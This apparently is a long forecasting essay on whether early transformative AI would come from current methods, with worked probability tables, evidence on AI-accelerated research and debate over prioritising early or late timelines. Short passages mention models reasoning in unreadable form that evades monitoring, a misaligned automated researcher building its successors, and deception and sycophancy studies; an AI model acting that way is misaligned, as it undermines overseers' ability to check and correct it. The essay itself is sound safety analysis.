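Out of 1,000 futures, current methods still produce transformative AI early in 180, but a break from current methods produces it early in 60 instead of 20. If transformative AI arrives early, the chance that current methods produced it is therefore 180/240, or 75%.

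Automated researchers would probably improve current methods too. Suppose that, if current methods suffice, the chances of arrival in the three periods change from 30%, 50% and 20% to 45%, 45% and 10%. Transformative AI then arrives early in 330 futures, and current methods produce it in 270 of them, so the chance of continuity is 270/330, or 82%.

| Arrival | Humans set the pace | Only the route through a break speeds up | Both routes speed up |
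|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 90% | 75% | 82% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 68% | 60% | 57% |
| After 2036 | 33% | 46% | 30% |

Without any speedup from AI systems that do research, the probability that transformative AI is built by current methods is 57 percentage points higher if it arrives early than if it arrives late. If these systems speed up only the route that requires a break from current methods, the gap shrinks to 29 points. If they speed up both routes, the gap is 52 points, so most of the link between short timelines and current methods remains.

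The result depends on which route gains more proportionally. The original Bayes factor for early arrival was 30% divided by 5%, or 6. Multiplying the 30% by 1.5 and the 5% by 3 halves the factor to 3. If automated research instead doubled both figures, to 60% and 10%, the factor would still be 6 and early arrival would still make continuity 90% likely. So faster research alone is no reason to abandon the coupling.

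This has a limit because no probability can exceed 100%. The 30% can grow only a little more than threefold, while the 5% can grow twentyfold. If research became so fast that transformative AI arrived before 2029 in every future, early arrival would be no evidence about the method, and the chance of continuity would stay at the prior of 60%. An extreme speed-up must therefore weaken the coupling, at least when the periods are several years long.

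Automated researchers might also find a better method even when current methods would have been enough. If developers switched to it in a tenth of the 270 early futures in the last column, the chance of continuity given early arrival would fall from 82% to 74%.

### How much research has sped up

The best measurement is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

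The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

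Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life". At the time of the assessment, AI was helping researchers work faster, but the objection depends on systems that can replace them. AI's role may soon change, since *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck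 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks into two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, as opposed to more compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This claim is therefore partly a forecast, and weaker evidence of how fast research was moving at the time than METR's measurements are.

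Others thought Anthropic had been slow to say so. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought its results showed that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

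Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own research in its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), though AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

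In late November, however, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. Good ideas get harder to find, so AI could be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress at its old rate. DeepMind's position may also have changed in the weeks between them. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but neither shows that the search for entirely new methods has sped up.

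Forecasts of full automation can help check the 15% in the reworked table. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before METR's assessment, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. With a 30% chance of full automation, and the chance of an early break without it still at 5%, the overall figure reaches 15% if fully automated researchers have about a 38% chance of finding the missing method and getting it into use before 2029. If the chance of full automation is 50%, they need only a 25% chance of doing so.

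Informed people still disagree about this. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If Erdil is right, the original table needs a much smaller correction.

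### Which research AI can do

Toby Ord objects that research is more than programming. If programming is half of the work and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast. To speed it up further, AI has to help with the other half, including deciding what to try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, a much larger increase than METR found in its overall progress.

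AI makes the largest gains on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026, models will complete half of large programming tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking, even when the tasks would take a person years or decades.

AI agents can also find new ways to solve a research problem when they have a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the failures and how to measure them.

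Judging which research is worth doing is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each set, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which another researcher would agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time.

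The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time. Almost every model was so close to 50% that luck could explain its score. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it, even though these models were much better at other work.

The test is small, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points for each model. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Better instructions might therefore close part of the gap.

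Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of the ability to find a break. Around 2000, most experts would probably have marked down a proposal to bet on neural networks. *TastyBench* avoids expert opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations. Frontier models were bad at this too, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of which projects advance AI.

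This suggests that current methods will gain more from AI's help at first than new ones. Developers already have benchmarks, code and training pipelines for language models, so AI agents can try thousands of small improvements and measure each one. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

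Lambert's reasoning also gives an argument for the other side. He expects that once AI can do the engineering, good ideas will be worth much more than good execution. A human researcher with an unusual idea would no longer need a team of engineers to try it. AI could therefore make a break from current methods more likely even before it had any research taste of its own.

### The compute that experiments need

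Even excellent automated researchers need chips on which to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute)

In Cotra's model, quadrupling the pace with the same number of chips requires sixteen times the labour, and one hundred times the labour gives only ten times the pace. With Tadepalli's weights, which give labour slightly more importance, quadrupling the pace requires about twelve times the labour.

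Cotra uses the same model to estimate how much AI is already helping at Anthropic. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace through better algorithms alone means improving them perhaps two to three times as fast. This takes four to nine times as much labour under the formula, and still more to maintain that pace as researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff put the figure at about twelve, although such reports may be too optimistic.

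Labour can therefore grow tenfold while progress only doubles, so forecasters who count research-years should not use the labour figure. A year in which AI multiplies labour by ten contains about three research-years if compute stays the same, because the square root of 10 is 3.2. If two normal years come before it, the chance of a successor to the transformer is about 5.2/14.2, or 37%.

The shortage of compute could hold back new methods more than improvements to current ones. Some methods show their advantage only in large experiments, as transformers did in computer vision, and a company can't run many of those at once. If AI proposes a thousand new designs, researchers still have to decide which few deserve a large training run. In *TASTE*, models do badly at this kind of judgement.

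But a method that learned much more efficiently would be an exception, because neither the experiments nor adoption would take long. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain uses the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, more than 3,000 times as much. If researchers found a method that learned as well as a person from the same experience and used about as much compute as the brain, they would need relatively little compute to test it and could immediately scale it up on chips they already had. Greenblatt expected that vastly superhuman AI would then follow almost at once.

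Greenblatt also thought that models might get better at learning on the job by extending their existing ability to learn from context, perhaps through reasoning in a form people can't read. He warned that this would greatly increase the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. It might count as an ordinary improvement to current methods, but it would still disrupt the work of researchers who monitor written reasoning.

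### The first automated researchers

The objection applies to transformative AI, but not to the first AI systems to take over the research. People have to develop the method for building those systems, with whatever partial help AI already gives them, because no automated researchers will exist yet to do it. If the first automated researchers arrive within a few years, people will have had little time to replace current methods, so a short timeline to them is still evidence that they will be built by current methods.

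In the version of the reworked table where both routes speed up, a break produces transformative AI early in 60 of 1,000 futures. Without automated research the number was 20, so in 40 of those futures the break happens early only because AI did the research. If current methods built the AI systems that did the research in those 40 futures, then current methods produced either transformative AI or the systems that discovered how to build it in 310 of the 330 early futures, or 94%. If only the route through a break speeds up, the figure is 220 of 240, or 92%. Both are slightly higher than the 90% in the original table.

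Forecasters therefore need to say which milestone they mean. Lifland and colleagues forecast separate dates for a superhuman AI researcher and for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They estimate that the two could be only months apart, but the methods used to build AI could still change in that time.

Anthropic's current speed-up doesn't show whether transformative AI has already arrived, because AI can double the pace of work at one AI company without doubling the pace of science as a whole. Systems that automate AI research could become transformative by being used in other fields, or they could produce a successor that becomes transformative in that way.

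For safety researchers, the first automated researchers may matter as much as transformative AI itself, because they could help design and train every later system, and companies may hand safety research to them. Lifland and colleagues warn that AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals they intend, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Safety research on today's systems could therefore matter even if transformative AI works quite differently. But it would have to produce results before the first automated researchers take over the work. At four times the normal pace, they could do two years' worth of research in six months and replace their own design.

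## Look for other cases where date and method come apart

People could also find a new method without help from automated researchers and fully develop it much faster than earlier methods. Or current methods could take decades to produce transformative AI for reasons other than their own limits. In either case, anyone who inferred the method from the arrival date would probably be wrong.

### Early arrival by a method that people find

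Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for a sudden break of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects someone to discover a different, brain-like way of learning. He thinks a small group could then take it from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run. He expects language models to help with the discovery only as ordinary research software does.

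Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which gives them impressive abilities quickly but limits them to what people already know. The brain shows that something better is possible. He regards the cortex, its outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so AI researchers still have at least one very powerful method to find.

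One objection is that with so much money at stake, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answered in 2025 that a $1 million prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and that a proof might still turn out to be simple. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. His point about incentives still holds, but the proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can't go beyond existing human knowledge. In June 2026, Byrnes had already withdrawn the word "plateau" from an older essay. He now compares language models to chess engines, which keep improving at chess without becoming dangerous. On this view, language models will always be bad at some other things that matter a great deal.

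The lack of warning follows from two guesses Byrnes makes about the new method. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch with about 2 × 10²² operations, which is a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4 and a fifteenth of Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. He also thinks that only 0 to 30 person-years of work separate the first version that seems relevant to AGI from superintelligence. He reasons that a system that can't copy human understanding has to build it up from nothing, and that once it can reach the human level it can keep improving, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go by playing against itself. If Byrnes is right, there is almost no adoption lag, and the timeline depends almost entirely on when the method is discovered.

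Byrnes expects that wait to last "probably 5 to 25 years", though he doesn't rule out a shorter or longer one. If the probability is spread evenly from mid-2030 to mid-2050, about a third of it falls before the end of 2036. In the worked example, transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by then in futures that need a break. Byrnes therefore differs from the example much more on the prior than on how quickly a break could come.

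Suppose a supporter of Byrnes is 95% sure that current methods can't produce transformative AI, and gives a new method only a 1% chance of producing it before 2029. Out of 1,000 futures, current methods produce it before 2029 in 15 (30% of the 50 where they can) and a new method does in 9.5 (1% of the other 950). If transformative AI did arrive before 2029, this supporter should put the chance that current methods produced it at 61%. For this supporter, such an early arrival would be better evidence that Byrnes was wrong about language models than that his method had come ahead of schedule.

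### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* that people will have a weaker version of any new method before they have the full one. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developers still needed many years to get this far, so a simple core doesn't make development quick. Early versions of a brain-like method might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain, so they would first become useful on very large clusters. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will automate large parts of AI research with far more hardware.

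He also expects developers to mix the new method with language models, or to train it partly by imitation, because this would bring useful results sooner. Progress would then look more like a change in the existing trend than a sudden, unexpected jump. Computers spent many years within the human range in chess and Go, and he estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one.

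Byrnes doubts that mixing would help. He thinks that if a student automatically repeated whatever a teacher said in the same situation, the habit would get in the way of understanding. He loosely compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suits his own view better, because it implies that language models will automate a substantial part of human work, and that a group with vast computing resources will then overtake the best humans over a year or two.

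They disagree mainly about whether a half-finished version would be worth using. The history of neural networks gives each of them some support. Neural networks were obscure for decades, as Byrnes expects the next method to be, but it then took ten more years of work to get from AlexNet to ChatGPT. AI has not yet had a jump like the one Byrnes describes, which is a reason to give it a low probability but not to ignore it.

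Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme jump, in which a team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone else has powerful AI. He gave about 10% to a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of normal progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thought there was a 65% chance that language models would be the key method, either for AGI or for automating the research. He called this view not very well considered, but couldn't imagine going above 90% or below 30%. The worked example gives a similar figure, 75%, for continuity if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036.

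Even without Byrnes's theory of the brain, the falling price of computing is a reason to expect a new method fairly soon. One reply to him noted that a human lifetime's worth of computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Many more groups will be able to run experiments on that scale. Its author thought such reasons alone justified at most a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

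### Two well-funded alternatives

Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever both left large AI companies and founded new ones to pursue other methods. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which learn from video and other noisy data to predict what will happen after an action, so that a system can plan. According to Fortune (2026), LeCun wants them to predict at the level of objects and concepts instead of individual pixels.

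LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April that it was "complete BS" to count on language models to reach human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he granted in October that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, and no car yet drives itself everywhere. In late November he repeated that training on written data alone would never be enough, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

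He often supports this by pointing out that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. This is a better argument against training on text alone than against current methods, because developers already train their models on images too, and then use reinforcement learning.

LeCun has been more precise about when the method will change than about when human-level AI will arrive. In January 2025 he said the language-model paradigm would last another three to five years, which means it would end between 2028 and 2030. If a new method took the lead then, it might not produce transformative AI right away.

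Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, says that AI has moved from an "age of scaling" back to an "age of research". The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* summarises his reasons, which are that today's models do well on hard benchmarks but fail at basic tasks, and that people learn far more efficiently. He suspects that human emotions help by acting as a "value function", a running estimate of how well things are going that guides learning before the final result is known. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045.

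His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion and might be close to a first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published in August. If the headline is accurate, the new method may add to language models rather than replace them, which would be the kind of mixture Greenblatt expects.

These companies weaken DeepMind's argument about incentives, since investors are now funding alternatives outside the leading developers. They also don't fit Byrnes's description of a small, unnoticed group. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Sutskever's company will use some of Nvidia's newest hardware. Both founders have a commercial interest in the view that language models will fall short. Even so, neither Sutskever's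 range nor Byrnes's begins before about 2030, so people who expect a new method mostly expect it later than forecasters who extrapolate from current methods.

### Late arrival by current methods

A late date for transformative AI is evidence that it will be built by new methods only if the delay comes from the limits of current ones. An outside cause, such as a law or a chip shortage, can postpone its arrival without showing that current methods are inadequate.

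The worked example can show how much the cause of a delay matters. Suppose an outside cause delays arrivals by one period, so that those due before 2029 happen between 2029 and 2036, and all others happen after 2036. The cause might delay both routes to transformative AI, or only the one that uses current methods.

| Arrival | Chance of continuity, no outside delay | Both routes delayed | Only current methods delayed |
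|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 90% | No arrivals | 0% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 68% | 90% | 56% |
| After 2036 | 33% | 52.5% | 64% |

If progress on current and new methods stops for the same length of time, an early date is still evidence for current methods, but all the dates move later. A forecaster can subtract the length of the delay and use the original table. If only progress on current methods stops, an early date is instead evidence for a new method. The 64% in the last column is probably too high, because people would have more time to find a new method even in futures where current methods would have been enough.

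**Law or agreement.** The effect of a legal restriction depends on how long it lasts and what it covers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

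Four 90-day waits add up to about a year, which is too short to change the table much. Human researchers could also keep looking for new methods during each wait. The rule would mostly slow research by AI, so it would also make an early break found by AI somewhat less likely.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not passed, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Because the ban concerns what a system can do, it would apply to a brain-like system as well as to a language model.

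Enforcement would be less even, because officials can find a large data centre much more easily than a few researchers with a small model. Byrnes considers it close to hopeless to regulate such researchers. He adds that people working on rivals to language models can easily present themselves as allies of campaigners against language models. A limit on compute would also give companies a reason to look for methods that need less compute. A long ban could therefore have the effect shown in the last column, and might even speed up a break.

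A chip or financing shock could hold back larger training runs. For example, TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, so a war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could delay those runs for years. Researchers could still test new methods on a small scale with the chips already in use. New methods that show their value only in large experiments would be delayed along with the current ones, but a method that needed little compute would gain an advantage.

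In late November, Parekh reports, Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their initial price of $83. If investors lost confidence in AI, the well-funded search for new methods might shrink before work on current ones. A company with large revenue can survive a long slump, but one that does research for years before selling anything depends on its investors. Cheap academic work on new methods would continue, as it did when AI funding fell in the past, but adoption would slow down. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published LSTM, a network that can retain information over long sequences, in 1997, when few people were interested in neural networks. Google began using it for voice search 18 years later.

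**Slow adoption.** Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so it can arrive long after developers have built systems capable of it. Customers may not trust the systems, laws may require a human to sign off, or firms may need years to reorganise. Meanwhile, research on new methods would continue at full speed, with more funding from AI's existing earnings. By the time the world had changed, the leading systems might work differently from those that first made the change possible. A forecaster who cares about the first dangerous systems should therefore use the date when developers build them, which could be early even if the transformation is late.

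### Milestones that came early

Past milestones offer a rough test of the coupling. In three well-known cases, AI reached a goal earlier than a forecaster had expected.

| Milestone | Forecast | Result | Was the method already dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a top professional at Go | About ten more years (Rémi Coulom, 2014) | March 2016 | Not in Go |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | 8% (Christiano) and at least 16% (Yudkowsky), 2021 | July 2025 | In part |
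| FrontierMath | 32% for the end of 2026 (Todd) | Saturated in September 2026 | Yes |

Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, gave his estimate in an interview with Wired and said he didn't like making predictions. The best programs then relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random. AlphaGo kept the search but added deep neural networks to choose and evaluate moves. Such networks had dominated image recognition since 2012 but were new to top-level Go. Someone who reasoned in 2014 that an early win would have to come from the methods then leading in Go would have been right about the search but would have missed the neural networks.

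The Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students with six very hard problems. When Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave their odds in 2021, large language models already existed, but nobody had yet made them good at mathematics by rewarding long chains of reasoning. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with this important addition solved five of the six problems in ordinary language. Another method could easily have won gold first, because in 2024 a DeepMind system that wrote its proofs in a formal language had come within one point of it.

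FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems, is the clearest case of continuity in method. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Anyone who made a forecast about it therefore already knew the kind of model that later saturated it, meaning scores became too high for the test to distinguish between strong systems.

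We can't infer much from three cases about how often early arrival means continuity. If we count the Olympiad as continuity, the dominant method reached the milestone in two of the three. Even if the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 9% to 99%. But the sample isn't random, because people remember these milestones partly for coming early. The last two cases are also hardly independent, since both rest on reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Finally, an outcome with a 16% chance is only mildly surprising.

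The larger problem is that the coupling is a claim about how early arrivals differ from late ones, and the table has no late ones. Chess would be an example. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, 29 years after that deadline. It had much faster hardware, but it still used the same basic method, a descendant of the search that Claude Shannon had described in 1950.

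The early cases show that a field's leading method can change within two years when a neighbouring field has already developed the replacement. None of them involves a method that went from obscurity to success without that preparation. A fairer test would start from a list of milestones drawn up in advance, such as the 32 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers, and record the method used for both the early and the late ones.

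## Weigh early arrival against late arrival

Someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance need not spend 20% of their effort on it. The priority of an arrival date depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if transformative AI arrives on that date. The same year of work may do much more good if it arrives in 2028 than in 2045. If early dates deserve extra weight, so do current methods, because transformative AI that arrives early will probably be built with them.

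Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI within the next 20 years with work aimed at AI in the five decades after that:

value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of arrival in each period, n is how well people today can aim work at that period, and r is the total effort everyone will have put into the problem before they need a solution. The last factor therefore measures neglectedness. The formula assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, which is reasonable when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, so one more researcher adds half as much in a field twice as large.

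Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the inputs, and their medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. They thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but direct work on it came out about three times as valuable, mostly because of the factor of 10 for neglectedness. That factor was also the least certain input. The five estimates of it ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the result falls to 0.46, which favours work on late arrival.

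### The case for early dates

In March 2026 Toby Ord argued that people in AI safety may be neglecting the possibility that transformative AI arrives late. Ryan Greenblatt replied that most of them should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought that work aimed at early arrival had more leverage.

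tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, condenses Greenblatt's reasons into neglectedness and tractability. If arrival is late, many more people, including world leaders, will probably have started to work on the problem, and existing projects will have had more time to pay off. If it is early, people can aim their plans more precisely, because they probably know which companies and countries will build the AI, who will govern it and roughly which methods developers will use. Knowing the methods is a benefit of the coupling, so the coupling is itself one of the reasons for giving early dates more leverage.

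Greenblatt added that early arrival is riskier, and that most work helps more where the risk is higher. The second claim is true only up to a point. If a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, its effect on the probability of success, p, is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% for early arrival and 20% for late arrival, effort does 0.25/0.16, or about 1.6 times, as much good in the early case. If the risks are 95% and 70%, it does only 0.0475/0.21, or about 0.23 times, as much. A strong pessimist therefore has a reason to focus on late arrival, where success is more achievable.

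Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if arrival is late, more so than work aimed at late dates would be if arrival is early. Someone who prepares for 2028 can make longer plans in 2029 if nothing has happened, but the time lost by preparing for 2040 can't be recovered if AI arrives in 2028. However, some projects take ten years whenever they start, so putting them off can also lose time.

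tlevin estimates leverage with a multiplier of 3 for years before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 for later years. The evidence for these figures is weak. They are the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey, and tlevin concedes that they may be "totally wrong".

The multipliers can still reverse a decision. In the post's example, someone could start a policy job in 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Greenblatt put 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. Without the multipliers, starting the job immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree first scores slightly more, 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the multipliers, the four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so starting immediately scores 87 and taking the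 degree first scores only 60.

### The case for late dates

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a narrow range of dates. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology. Wiblin (2026) reports the same median in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July.

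Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival. He thinks AI safety professionals already do a lot to prepare for it, but underrate projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

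That figure leaves out leverage, which Ord treats as a separate multiplier. If work counts three times as much in the futures where AI arrives early, those futures have a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the rest have 0.8. The book then keeps only 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of its weighted value. To beat a project that takes effect immediately, it would have to do at least 1.75 times as much good if it appeared in time. This may not be hard to achieve. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, and that this matters little if its impact would otherwise be 10 or 100 times as large.

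Resources also grow with time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At 20% a year, it would be about four times as large in 2035 as in 2027. This seems to conflict with the argument from neglectedness, since a larger field makes each extra researcher less valuable. How to resolve the conflict depends on whether a project grows with the field. A technical result produced today becomes a smaller share of the total as the field grows, while a training programme whose graduates train others may keep its share. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, a permanent 1% increase in that effort is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt modelled work that multiplies in this way and found late arrival about one and a half times as valuable to work on as early arrival.

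However, growth isn't certain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the main funders have much of their wealth invested in AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, transformative AI would probably arrive later, but safety researchers might have less money in the meantime.

Understanding should improve too, and a later date might open up options that look hopeless now. Ord thinks that by 2035 the leading companies, the governments and the core technologies of AI could all have changed, and that mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular. These possible changes are also a reason to doubt that anyone today can aim work well at 2035. They lower n_late in Cotton-Barratt's formula, which supports Greenblatt's side of the debate.

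### What success is worth at each date

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, adds this to the comparison. They distinguish two kinds of impact:

- impact on takeover = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without takeover
- impact on the future's trajectory = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

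They consider three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading US companies to do it in a world much like the present one, and they expect very rapid progress afterwards. By the end of 2035, the US would probably still lead, but China might have overtaken it, and there might have been a slump after current methods reached their limits. By the end of 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead, AI would be a familiar part of the economy, and progress after automation would probably be slower.

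Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance that humanity avoids each of four problems that would rule out a very good future. Each estimate assumes no takeover and that humanity has avoided the problems in the rows above. Taylor's figure comes first.

| Chance of... | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
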